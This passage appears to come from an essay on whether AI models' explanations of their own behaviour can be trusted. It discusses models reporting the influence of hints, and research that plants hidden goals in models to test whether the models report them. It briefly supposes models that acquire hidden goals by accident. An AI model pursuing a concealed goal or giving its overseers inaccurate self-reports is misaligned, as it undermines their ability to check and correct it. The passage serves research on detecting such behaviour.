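How much evidence users need depends on how they will use the explanations. A manager who only wants to know how the chatbot will rank the next applicants can rely on explanations that predict its rankings well, even if an outsider could have written them. An investigator who wants to rely on explanations when she can't check the cause of the behaviour also needs evidence that the explanations and the behaviour share a cause, because an explanation that is right only because the behaviour usually has a conventional cause may fail when the situation changes.

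The models that Guo and colleagues trained come fairly close to being reliable for one narrow kind of explanation. When their behaviour changed, their accounts of how a hint affected them mostly changed to match. But the questions named the hint, so the models never had to discover the cause themselves.

Reports about hidden goals are much harder to check. Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers know the true goal only when they have planted it, which they can do in an experimental model but not in one that acquired a goal by accident. Researchers could still plant many different goals, train a model to report some of them, and test whether it also reports the kinds left out of that training. If it does, its reports about unplanted goals would be more credible, although a goal that arose by accident might differ from all the planted ones.
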